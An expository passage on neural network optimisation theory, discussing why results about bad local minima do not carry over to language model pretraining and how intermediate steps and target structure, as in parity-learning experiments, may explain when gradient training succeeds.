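Language models are among the largest networks in use, but they have far fewer parameters than training tokens (words or pieces of words). Alibaba trained its open Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. The largest has 235 billion parameters, about one for every 150 tokens, and the smallest has 0.6 billion, about one for every 60,000.

The theorems that use a full-rank Jacobian to rule out bad minima don't apply to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Each token is a separate prediction that the model has to get right, so the Jacobian cannot have full rank.

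The lowest attainable loss isn't zero either. Suppose that a passage appears many times in the data and continues with one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The best possible prediction gives them those probabilities, and its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67

Nobody knows the lowest loss that a given model could reach on its whole training set, so nobody can tell whether a run ended in a bad local minimum. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, but that doesn't show that the smaller one got stuck, because the smaller one may have no better setting of its weights. The Hessians that Granziol measured in language models show how the loss surface curves where training stopped, but not how far the loss there is above the lowest possible.

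The question of performance on new data also changes for language models. They train on much of their text only once or a few times, so their loss on a fresh batch is close to their loss on unseen text. This leaves them little opportunity to fit the training data perfectly and then fail on new text. The volume hypothesis would also need restating, because it compares parameter settings that fit every training example, and here there may be no such settings. One could instead compare settings with equally low loss, but the experiments that draw whole networks at random have used far smaller models and data sets.

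In their main parity experiments, Barak and colleagues drew new examples at every step, as in pretraining. A network that is failing under these conditions stays on a plateau rather than memorising the data, and whoever is training it may not know whether another thousand steps would be enough.

### Downhill paths instead of missing traps

Another explanation is that training succeeds if a steep enough path leads from ordinary starting weights to a good solution, regardless of bad minima elsewhere. In the spiked matrix-tensor model, for example, gradient flow finds the signal even though exponentially many bad minima still exist.

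Training can fail even when a downhill path exists. Furman and colleagues proved that in their tree tensor networks, a path that never goes uphill leads to a lower loss from every parameter setting that isn't already optimal, even when the target is a parity function. They conclude that bad local minima don't explain why targets like parity are harder than ordinary ones in these networks. An explanation of why training works in practice must therefore rely on some property that practical tasks have and parity lacks.

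One possible reason training succeeds on practical tasks is that they have useful intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with tuples of k small pictures, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The network had to find the parity of the slopes. One training method used only the final answer, while the other also used the correct slope for each picture. The second method did better with 2,500 training steps than the first did with 20,000, and its advantage grew rapidly with k. Both methods used networks that could represent the solution, but the labels for individual pictures made the gradient informative.

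The target can also include the intermediate steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of limited size need at least about n^(k−1) training steps to learn a parity of k bits out of n, when k is at least 2. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 training steps for three bits and 100 for two. The paper uses a chain of parities in which each answer helps with the next, which reduces a problem with three unknown bits to one with two.

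Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues generalised this idea in 2023. As Edelman and colleagues describe it, the training time depends on the largest number of new bits that the network has to discover at once. Compare the targets

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃

Both targets contain the same product of three bits. A network can learn the first by adding one bit at a time, from x₁ to x₁x₂ to the full product, but in the second it has to find all three bits together. The argument about paths is therefore testable, because we can use the target's structure to predict how hard training will be before training a network.

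A network may learn to classify photographs in similar steps, using edges to detect wheels and then wheels to detect cars. A more speculative version of the argument is that, although many parameter settings compute the same function, each may lie next to different new functions. Training could then get stuck on a partial solution at one setting but quickly reduce the loss from another setting that computes the same function. Large networks might train well because small parameter changes connect useful partial solutions.

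No theorem shows that this happens for photographs or text. The explanation also risks becoming circular unless we can predict the paths, since any successful run must have followed some path to its solution. For functions of bits, the number of bits that a network must discover at once predicts them, but nobody has an equally precise measure for the tasks large networks learn in practice.
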